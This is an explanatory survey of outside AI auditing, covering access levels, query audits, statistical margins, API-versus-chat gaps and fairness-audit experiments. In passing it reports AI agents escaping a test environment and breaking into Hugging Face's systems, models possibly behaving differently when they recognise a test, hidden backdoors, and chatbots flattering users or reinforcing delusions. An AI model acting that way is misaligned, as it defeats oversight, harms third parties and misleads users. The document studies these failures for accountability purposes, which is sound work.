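# Auditing AI systems from outside: what behavioural data must be released, and to whom

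## What auditing from outside means and what data it uses

An AI audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system against criteria that the auditor sets in advance, which may come from a statute, an industry standard or the developer's own claims about its product. Auditors outside a company rarely see its code or the numbers inside its models, so they study what the system received and what it did in response. Records of this, from tests or ordinary use, are behavioural data.

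Outside audits of software adapt an older method, the "audit study", which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known version about jobs, researchers send equally good résumés to real employers, some under a name such as Emily and others under a name such as Lakisha, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a consistent difference in replies points to the name as its cause. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using the method on internet platforms and noted an important difference. A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually, whereas an audit of a search engine examines a single company, which can be expected to fight back.

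### Who carries out an audit

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by who hires them. An internal auditor is part of the company. An external auditor is an independent party that the company hires, under a contract that usually fixes the scope. A third-party auditor has no such contract. This group includes regulators, journalists, non-profit groups and most academic researchers. These terms are not settled, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "third-party" for independent auditors who see a company's confidential material by arrangement with it.

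The more independent auditors are, the less access they tend to have. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own teams can typically inspect everything, trusted outside auditors and regulators see part of it, and researchers, campaigners and users see only what the product shows them. "Audit" may be too strong a word for a company's internal checks, and *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that a product team checking its own work is doing "evaluation" or "assurance". Even a good audit only produces information, which a court, a regulator or the public must then use to hold anyone to account.

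### The model and the system around it

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, known as a logit, then at temperature *T* the token's probability is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. For example, if the only two candidates have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token is drawn 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 percent of the time at temperature 0.5. A token's log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 73 percent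 has a logprob of about −0.31.

Because AI systems sample their answers, the same question can get two different answers even when nobody has changed the system. A single answer therefore proves little, and auditors have to repeat their questions.

Outside auditors usually test a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Companies sell developers access to their models this way, with each model at its own address, or endpoint. Testing through an API is cheap and easy to automate. But most people use the model in a chat app, where the company's software handles their text before the model receives it. The software may first choose which of several models handles the request (routing), perhaps by subscription tier or because the account belongs to an experimental group. It puts the company's standing instructions (the system prompt)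 before the question, and may add earlier conversations or stored facts about the user (memory). The model may run a web search before it answers, and a filter may block or change the reply before the user sees it.

These layers change what auditors measure. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, once through the API and once through the chat website. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. On one test of common-sense reading, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94 percent through the API and 75 percent on the website. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests did not close the gap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may come from different models behind the same name, since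 companies do not generally reveal exactly which version produced a given reply. Even if it does, testing through the API can still misrepresent what website users experience. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used a second model to play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and found that ChatGPT-4o referred them to outside help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API.

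Hiring software raises the same difficulty. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur observe that the city's rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process in which an employer uses it.

### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes three terms for access from software testing and adds a fourth.

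With **black-box access**, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs, for example by typing questions into ChatGPT and saving the replies. The auditor tests the model and its filters together, and so cannot tell which of them produced a refusal.

**Grey-box access** gives the auditor some of the model's internal values as well as its output. For example, an API may return the logprob of each token along with the text, which lets the auditor see how close the model came to saying something else. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access as a scale that starts with the bare output, then adds logprobs, and then adds the model's hidden layers (its intermediate stages of calculation) one by one.

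**White-box access** lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a particular input). The auditor can also train the model further. Diakopoulos gives the example of doing this to check whether the safety guardrails survive.

**Outside-the-box access** gives auditors information about a model's context, including its training data, documentation, internal test results and deployment. A case that Cen and Alur describe shows why this is useful. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, and the public learned of this in 2021 from a whistleblower. An outsider watching the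 feed might have noticed more angry posts, but the reason for them was in the formula's design, and the evidence that the company knew was in its internal research.

Cen and Alur think auditors need at least black-box access, while Casper and colleagues think such access is too little for a rigorous audit.

### Methods of collecting evidence

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for auditing a platform. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, listed six in its survey *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), because it treated API audits as a separate method. It wrote the survey chiefly for the UK's online-safety regulator.

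| Method | What the auditor does | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program, or a plain-English account of it | Learning what the system's designers meant it to optimise | Codebases are huge, and effects are hard to see in code |
| User survey | Asks people about their experience | A rough picture of problems worth investigating | Unreliable memory, pressure to answer in a certain way |
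| Scraping audit | Runs a program that clicks through pages and saves them | Describing and comparing what a platform displays | A small change of layout can break the program |
| API audit | Requests data through the platform's API | The same, with easier automation | The API may not offer the data the auditor needs |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | Finding what a given kind of user may see | An imitation user is only a proxy for a real one |
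| Crowd-sourced audit | Recruits real users to record what they see | Comparing what different people actually get | Needs a custom tool for each platform |

One way to audit a system is to read its code, and regulators have tried compelling this kind of disclosure. American Airlines ran a reservation system, SABRE, that listed its own flights ahead of better ones, and in 1984 a US regulator ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work for modern platforms. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, keeping part of it secret so that spammers couldn't exploit it, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of the published code did. A program that depends on personal data may also misbehave only with particular data, which someone reading the code does not have.

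The remaining methods look at behaviour, and they differ in how well they establish causes. Surveys and scraping involve no random assignment, so if poorer users report worse search results, the platform may be treating them differently or they may be searching for different things. Sock puppets let the auditor vary one trait and hold the rest fixed, as with the résumés. But Sandvig and colleagues feared that automated scraping and fake accounts would breach platforms' terms of service and the US law against unauthorised computer access. They preferred crowd-sourcing, though they found it absurd that paying people to do the same task could be legal when using a program might not be.

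Audits of chatbots adapt these methods. In a query audit, researchers send chosen inputs to a system and analyse the outputs. They can use the API or automate the chat website, as Wang and colleagues did. In a data donation, users give researchers their own records of a service. Diakopoulos considers donated records more realistic than data from simulated users, and this realism also makes the findings harder for the company to dismiss.

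### What a statistical test can establish

Whatever the method, the auditor gets a sample and must decide what to conclude from it. Cen and Alur treat this as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose a rule says that a hiring tool may not select men and women at rates more than 5 percentage points apart. Let *g* be the tool's true gap minus 5 points, so the tool complies if *g* ≤ 0, and let compliance be the null hypothesis. The test's false-alarm rate is the chance of flagging a tool that complies, which auditors conventionally cap at 5 percent. Its power is the chance of flagging a tool that breaks the rule.

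Suppose the tool actually selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, double the permitted gap. With the records of 100 men and 100 women, a standard test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate detects the violation only about 18 percent of the time, so finding no violation in an audit of that size is very weak evidence that the tool complies. With 2,000 of each, the test detects the violation about 95 percent of the time.

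Cen and Alur draw two conclusions from the New York law, which asks for a "statistically significant" audit without naming the null hypothesis. First, a significance test can only provide evidence against a presumption, so if the law presumes compliance, no amount of data can yield a statistically significant finding that an employer complied. Second, the presumption affects who wants the data released. An employer presumed compliant benefits from releasing as little as possible, while one that must overturn a presumption of bias has good reason to supply records.

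Other audits classify individual cases, for instance by scoring how likely each chatbot reply is to be a lie. Goyal and colleagues grade these lie detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Four classes of behavioural data and who holds them

**Answers to tests** belong at first to whoever ran the test. An outside auditor who runs one keeps the questions and replies and can publish them. Companies also run their own tests, often on versions that outsiders can't access, and Casper and colleagues found that companies disclosed the methods and results selectively. Tests can probe situations that have not yet arisen, but they don't measure how often such situations occur.

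The fullest **record of real use** is a usage log, which gives the date, the user's input, the system's output and the version that produced it. The company holds the log, and each user can see at most their own part. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on how people use their chatbots, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that independent evaluators have to take these at face value. The New York rules require auditors to use "historical data" from a tool's actual use, and allow "test data" only where the historical data are too few. Even a complete log can lack information an auditor needs. The rules forbid guessing an applicant's race or sex, so people whose details the employer never collected are left out of the analysis.

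**A history of versions and changes** records which model, system prompt and filters were in use each day. By default, only the company has it. Outsiders see a product name, which can stay the same while the company swaps the model or rewrites its instructions. Kirgis and colleagues tested one endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Without a dated history, outsiders can't tell when that has happened.

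**Incident reports** describe particular failures and harms. They are scattered among users, companies' complaint desks, newspapers and court files, and regulators reliably receive them only where a law requires it. Such laws can be narrow. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", which the law ties to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that no reporting duty applied when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

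By default, the company holds most of the data an outside auditor would want, apart from the auditor's own tests and whatever users have kept. Anyone who proposes to change that has to answer three questions. How open should access be, given that a conversation log that would help a researcher may also expose the person who wrote it? How should access vary between domains such as hiring software, social media feeds and chatbots, where legal rights of access already differ? And how can the recipient know that the data are faithful, meaning that they match what the system did for real users, with nothing relevant altered or left out?

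## Audits that put test questions to deployed systems

Query audits are the most common kind of outside audit because they need little more than an account and a set of questions. The auditor decides which harm to look for, writes inputs that would reveal it, chooses where to send them, sends them more than once, scores the outputs, and estimates how much chance could have changed the result.

### Gender Shades

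*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known early example, tested three commercial systems that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The systems came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Researchers' test photos at the time included few dark-skinned women, so a high average score was little evidence of how well the software classified them. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. The highest error rate among the three systems was 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, 12.0 percent for darker-skinned men, 7.1 percent for lighter-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

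All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31 and 23 percent of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that being named in public made a difference, although companies were not randomly assigned to the first audit.

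### Designing the test

What counts as a failure depends on which harm an audit is looking for. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of how New York's courts govern the use of AI, lists three things to measure about a failure: how often it happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Research on legal AI has measured only how often failures happen. General-purpose models answer 58 to 82 percent of case-law questions incorrectly, and commercial legal research tools give wrong or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent, but nobody has graded which of these errors would damage a case or which a lawyer would notice. Some errors are also much easier to count than others. A grader can look up an invented citation, but has to redo the research to find a precedent that the document should have cited and didn't.

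One reason to set the criterion in advance is that the same records can support opposite verdicts. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than it did white defendants. The developer answered that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, under which a given score should correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Each claim was correct under the definition of fairness it used.

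The next step is to write inputs that differ in only one respect, like the résumés with different names in the older audit studies. With some pairs, the auditor does not need to know the correct answer to either input. One benchmark that Wang and colleagues used measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It pairs each post from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute with a rewritten version in which right and wrong are reversed. A model that sides with the writer in both versions must be wrong in one of them.

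To audit a social media feed, which adapts to what people watch and click, the auditor has to imitate a whole user rather than send a single message. Older audits did this with sock puppets, fake accounts that followed a script. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model simulates the user. Its instructions specify a gender, an age, a US city, a race, a level of education and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. This makes it easy to create thousands of varied users. But the model also generates the clicks, so if its 70-year-old "Committed Conservative" behaves like a stereotype, the audit measures how the platform treats that stereotype rather than how it treats real people in that group.

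The auditor then chooses between testing the consumer product and calling an API. Testing the product takes more care. Wang and colleagues opened new accounts, started a fresh browser profile for each trial and put every question in a new chat. They waited until all the sessions were ready, then submitted each question to the websites and the APIs within seconds, so that a model update was unlikely to happen in between. They sent at most 150 questions per three hours to limit the load on the companies' servers and avoid triggering bot detection. Kirgis and colleagues instead had research assistants paste each message into ChatGPT by hand.

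Auditors can repeat questions to measure how stable the answers are. Wang and colleagues asked each question five times. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9 percent of the time through the API and 94.8 percent on the websites. The gap between API and website was widest for GPT 5.4 Thinking, at 96.5 against 90.9 percent. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, but recurring faults included presenting outdated figures as current and rules from one part of the UK as applying everywhere. Over weeks, answers to the same question may differ because of random variation or because the model has changed, and telling these causes apart requires other methods.

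Scoring is simple when a question has one right answer. Wang and colleagues used a program, backed by a small language model, to extract and grade the answers, and when they checked 1,280 items by hand, they agreed with it 98.7 percent of the time. Judging a conversation is harder. Kirgis and colleagues had two people rate every ChatGPT reply for eight behaviours, such as pushing back on a false belief or reinforcing it. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.41, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Each person agreed more with GPT-5's ratings of the same replies than with the other person's. The main findings were the same whichever grader the researchers used, which is somewhat reassuring, although people and models can make the same mistakes.

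### What recent audits of chatbots found

The largest of the recent audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), concerns news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They used the free versions on default settings because most people do. The questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

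They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and a problem of some kind in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common fault. 31 percent of answers cited no source, cited one that did not support the claim, or had a similar failing. 20 percent had significant problems with accuracy.

The ranking of the assistants depends heavily on the criterion. Gemini came last overall, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, against 30 to 37 percent for the others, and almost all of that difference came from sourcing. But it ranked first for factual accuracy in the EBU's counts, where journalists found significant inaccuracies in 14 percent of its answers, compared with 16 percent for Perplexity, 18 percent for Copilot and 20 percent for ChatGPT.

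The choice of questions matters as much. Not counting sourcing problems, 48 percent of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more questions about fast-moving stories would have produced a higher overall rate of problems. The results also went out of date quickly. By the time the EBU published them in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

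The Dutch data protection regulator tested chatbots' voting advice before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok the views of 1,500 fictitious voters and asked which three parties fitted each voter best, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). The regulator's press release, *AP warns* (2025), reported that either the hard-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56 percent of cases, and in more than 80 percent for one chatbot. These figures alone do not establish bias, since the invented voters might have leaned towards those two parties. Better evidence is that the chatbots almost never suggested some parties, even to voters whose views matched those parties' positions exactly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

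Chatbots did better in a test from August 2026. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. They put 30 such questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly rejected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

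The NPR and EBU results are compatible, because the tests took place more than a year apart and a chatbot can reject a false story while citing a page that doesn't support its answer.

### How much of a result could be chance

Suppose an auditor sends a loan-screening system 100 applications under men's names and 100 under women's names, and it approves 60 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. The gap is 10 points. For approval rates *p₁* and *p₂* and *n* independent queries per group, the usual 95 percent margin of error for the gap is

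1.96 × √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n*].

With these numbers, the square root is √(0.0024 + 0.0025) = 0.07, and the margin is about 14 points. The true gap could plausibly range from 24 points in favour of men to 4 points in favour of women. With 1,000 applications per group, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, and the auditor can be fairly confident that the system favours men by 6 to 14 points. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many queries. A margin of 2 points would take about 4,700 per group.

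The formula assumes that the queries are independent, which repeated questions are not. Suppose the 1,000 applications in each group are 50 different applications, each sent 20 times. If decisions on the same application have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 queries then give as much information as about 95 independent ones, and the margin of error is back at 14 points. Matching the groups, by using the same 50 applications in both with only the names changed, helps because an unusually weak application then lowers both approval rates, and much of its effect cancels out of the gap.

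The same caution applies to the EBU's audit. Its 2,709 answers cover only 30 questions, so for news questions in general, the margin on its figure of 45 percent must be considerably wider than the 2 points or so that independent answers would give. Wang and colleagues often got the same result twice, which suggests that an auditor with a fixed budget will usually learn more about a system's average behaviour by asking new questions than by repeating old ones.

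Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose 3,000 independent queries produce no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. The audit therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations. In general, the highest failure rate that a clean run can't rule out is about 3 divided by the number of queries. A perfect score on 30 questions, the number in the NPR test, is compatible with a failure rate of about 10 percent.

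To lower the limit to one in a million, an auditor would need to ask three million questions without seeing a failure. At 150 questions per three hours, that would take almost seven years. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so a failure far too rare for an outside audit to find can still happen to many people.

Auditors can look for rare failures by writing inputs likely to provoke them, as NPR and NewsGuard did with their loaded questions. This finds more failures per query, but auditors can't estimate from the results how often those failures happen in ordinary use. The EBU, by contrast, ignored difficulty when it picked its questions.

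### How test conversations differ from real ones

Even a very large sample covers only the kind of input that the auditor sent. The EBU took its questions from real searches, but it advised broadcasters to ask the assistant to use their reporting where possible, for example by adding "Use NPR sources where possible." Many broadcasters also lifted, for the test, the blocks that normally keep AI companies off their websites. In daily use, few people would add such a request, and the assistants would usually have less of the broadcasters' material, so the error rate could be higher or lower than 45 percent.

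Long conversations are harder to imitate. In one of the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the model playing the user wrote that it was calling a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, then that it had reached the hospital, and it kept chatting throughout. ChatGPT-5 replied as though this were normal. A real person in an ambulance might well have stopped typing, so it is hard to know what the later replies show about real emergencies.

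The length of a test can also change its conclusion. Over 20 turns in the chat app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the simulated users to outside help about equally often. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then steadily declined, while ChatGPT-5's started low and increased towards the end. An audit that stopped after five turns would have favoured the older model, although help probably matters more as a delusion deepens. Real conversations of this kind can go on for hours, over several sessions.

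Wang and colleagues switched off memory and chat history, and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats, so that one conversation could not affect the next. This makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because many users have personalisation switched on. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes a chatbot more likely to reinforce delusions, but their design could not test this.

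Sock puppets restore some personalisation but require considerable resources. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertising that TikTok shows to minors, needed machines that could analyse videos in real time and people to watch the accounts continuously. It covered four topics in one location, and its main data collection lasted ten days. Each simulated teenager had a new account and a single interest, whereas real teenagers have several interests and often a long history on the platform.

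Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### When the API is a poor guide to the product

An auditor who uses the cheaper API can't ignore the 3.4-point accuracy gap that Wang and colleagues measured, or correct for it by subtracting a few points, because the systems also rank differently on the API and the website. They ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by website score, and the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.52. The rankings agreed well where the systems differed widely and hardly at all where they were close. On a benchmark for social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower on the website (90.8 to 93.9 percent).

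The direction of the error is also hard to predict. On the sycophancy benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than on the website, so an API audit would have missed much of the flattery that users get. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. Anyone comparing the two models through the API alone would therefore have overestimated how much OpenAI had improved its product.

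The sources a chatbot displays can also differ between its consumer version and its API. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT's consumer version mostly displayed editorial content and product reviews, while its API tended to display sources from manufacturers and brands. Gemini's API displayed far more social media and other user-generated content than its consumer version did. A study of whether chatbots steer shoppers towards advertisers' own pages could therefore reach opposite conclusions about ChatGPT depending on which version it tested. The comparison cannot identify the cause of these differences, because the versions differ in model settings and other things that the companies control.

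Wang and colleagues tried to recreate the product by adjusting the API's settings. On two benchmarks, varying the sampling settings, including the temperature, made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight comparisons. Varying how much reasoning the model could do made a significant difference in one comparison out of eight. Adding the publicly circulated system prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent from run to run as the website's, but the accuracy gap remained. An outsider who can't switch the product's other layers on and off one at a time can't find the cause of that gap, and has to test the product itself to learn what its users get.

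## Controlled experiments on how much access and data an audit needs

Auditors who can only send a system questions often can't tell why it behaves as it does. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some have tested this with experiments in which they knew the right answer in advance and checked how well auditors with different access and data could find it.

### The dispute over black-box access

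Casper and colleagues criticise black-box audits on five grounds. A system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors rely on hunches about which ones matter, and they have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (harmful behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger). Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. Audit results can be misleading, because a system may pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct only those answers. Explanations based on outputs alone are unreliable, and a language model's account of a decision often does not match how it reached that decision. Black-box audits also give developers little help fixing problems.

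With white-box access, an auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use them to find inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, whose weights anyone can download, then sent the same text to the closed models. This supports their case for gradients, but it also means that an outsider can get some of the benefit without the company's permission.

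They also argue that internal access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier does no better than chance, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers, even in conversations that nobody tested. But the classifier may fail because it is a bad one, and if it succeeds, that shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may not use.

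Cen and Alur argue that black-box access to the trained model is the one form of access an auditor can't do without. Developers could use the same training data, training procedure or architecture (the model's layout without the weights) to build many different models, which could differ in accuracy and fairness. Only the trained model provides direct evidence about what the company released, and black-box access is the least intrusive way to examine it. They compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components.

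Black-box access reveals few trade secrets, and auditors can use it to test situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works on different companies' systems and after a redesign. Cen and Alur contrast this with auditing a human hiring team, which would have to assess a stack of applications for every test and could easily misreport how it normally decides. They acknowledge that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which matter in much of US law, or whether the developer followed good practice.

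Cen and Alur overstate the reliability of black-box audits when they write that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Wang and colleagues found differences between APIs and chat websites even when nobody was trying to deceive them, and a company could also deliberately give auditors special answers. Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as a problem for future work.

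Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied to Casper and colleagues on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She writes that she uses all the historical data she can get, rather than hunches about inputs, and so sees how the system treated actual people. She accepts that a black-box audit can't locate a fault or help to fix it, but thinks an auditor's job is only to decide whether something is going wrong. An auditor who also sold repairs, she argues, would have an incentive to find repairable problems. If a system consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests, she does not care about its underlying reasoning.

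The two sides mostly have different audits in mind. O'Neil's argument is persuasive for a hiring or medical tool that makes the same kind of decision about thousands of people, but much weaker for a general-purpose model whose worst failures may not have happened yet. If no user has asked a chatbot for help with a weapon, past records can't show whether it could give any. Tests for such abilities also depend heavily on the auditor's skill at drawing them out, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

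O'Neil's method also requires access that most outsiders lack. She gets her records from companies that cooperate or through regulators that require them. Her reply therefore works only if the records are complete and accurate.

### Measuring what access is worth

Auditors need more than access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could not query the main model involved. Goyal, Cen and colleagues use this case to argue that regulators should consider access together with data and computing power. They designed an experiment to measure how the three combine.

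Goyal and colleagues simulate the auditor with a small neural network called a probe. The probe receives what an auditor with a given level of access would see, and learns from examples to estimate some property of the audited model. In their levels of access, a simple classifier's raw score takes the place of logprobs, followed by the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They measure data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the probe. They trained probes at every combination of access, data and computing power, ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, and scored the probes on cases they had not seen.

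They plot the scores as level curves, like contour lines on a map, with each curve joining combinations of resources that produce the same score. If an auditor does equally well with 100 queries and logprobs as with 1,000 queries and no logprobs, both points are on the same curve, and logprobs can replace 900 queries at that score. Where a curve runs parallel to the query axis, more queries do not improve the audit.

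The curves show only what this type of probe achieved, so a better auditing method might need fewer resources. They also slightly overstate the probe's typical performance, because each point is the best of 64 runs. In one case the best run scored 0.81 and the average was 0.78.

### Fairness gaps

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between the rates at which a classifier says yes to two groups.

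Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, rewarding some for large gaps and penalising others for them so that the gaps would vary. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 of its answers, half for each group.

More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor who has enough outputs gains little from seeing how the model produced them. Cen and Alur reached the same conclusion about New York's hiring law, which concerns a tool's outcomes and not how it reaches them.

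Larger probes also reduced the error, by 0.02 to 0.10, but this may matter little for real audits. With many queries, the smallest probes had layers only one or two neurons wide, and a human auditor can subtract one average from another without training a network.

The classifiers were also far simpler than commercial software. They took five numbers as input, had three hidden layers and were trained on synthetic data. The exact error reductions probably won't carry over to a real hiring tool, but the reason that outputs are enough should still apply.

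### Incomplete, aggregated and synthetic records

Goyal and colleagues' classifiers answered every query in full, but auditors of real decision systems often have to work with records that someone else has selected, trimmed or disguised to protect privacy. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tested how much this affects audits.

The three researchers, all at the University of Oxford, used two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained one model to predict who would reoffend within three years and another to predict who had public health insurance. They audited each model on the full test data, repeating this over 100 random splits, to get a baseline range for the racial disparity in its predictions. They then degraded the data, repeated the audit and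 counted how often the new estimates fell inside the baseline range. Because the real disparities were fairly small, they also created versions of the data with large disparities by reassigning people to different racial groups.

They gave the simulated auditor three kinds of access, each of which has a real precedent:

| What the auditor receives | Real case |
|---|---|
| Only totals for each group: how many people the model flagged or cleared, rightly and wrongly | A Dutch human rights body's 2021 investigation of an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud |
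| Individual records with the model's predictions | ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS |
| Individual records without predictions, plus a description of the model, which the auditor uses to build a copy | The campaign group La Quadrature du Net's 2023 audit of a French benefits algorithm |

Totals worked well, even with random noise added for privacy. The technique, differential privacy, changes each count slightly so that nobody can tell from the published figures whether a particular person is in the data. A smaller value of the parameter ε gives stronger protection but larger errors, averaging 1/ε people per count. Suppose a model flags 200 of the 500 people in a group, or 40 percent. With ε = 0.5, the count is off by about 2 people and the rate by 0.4 percentage points. With ε = 0.05, the errors grow to about 20 people and 4 points, enough to hide a real disparity. Zaccour and colleagues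 found that ε needed to be about 0.5 for 1,000 records, while samples above 5,000 gave reliable results even at 0.05.

With totals, the auditor can compare only the groups that the company chose to count. Individual records allow other comparisons, but they fail in more ways.

Small samples sometimes suggested a gap in the wrong direction. When the parole model actually disadvantaged Black people by 7 points, more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 records and 25 percent of samples of 500 records suggested that it disadvantaged White people.

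Missing columns are harder to notice, because outsiders seldom have a full list of a model's inputs. An auditor who queries a model with records that lack an important input, such as a person's criminal history, gets different predictions from the ones the company acted on. Where the disparity was large, removing important inputs made it look smaller, sometimes small enough to miss. Removing unimportant inputs did little harm at first, but results became unreliable once five to seven were removed from the parole data, or only two or three from the insurance data.

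Missing data that affects one group more than another also distorts the result. Zaccour and colleagues deleted 1 percent of the values in the five most important columns, but only for the disadvantaged group. After that, 72 percent of the estimates fell inside the baseline range, and 25 percent did when the auditor had to build a copy of the model. Many of the misses were small and would not have changed an auditor's verdict.

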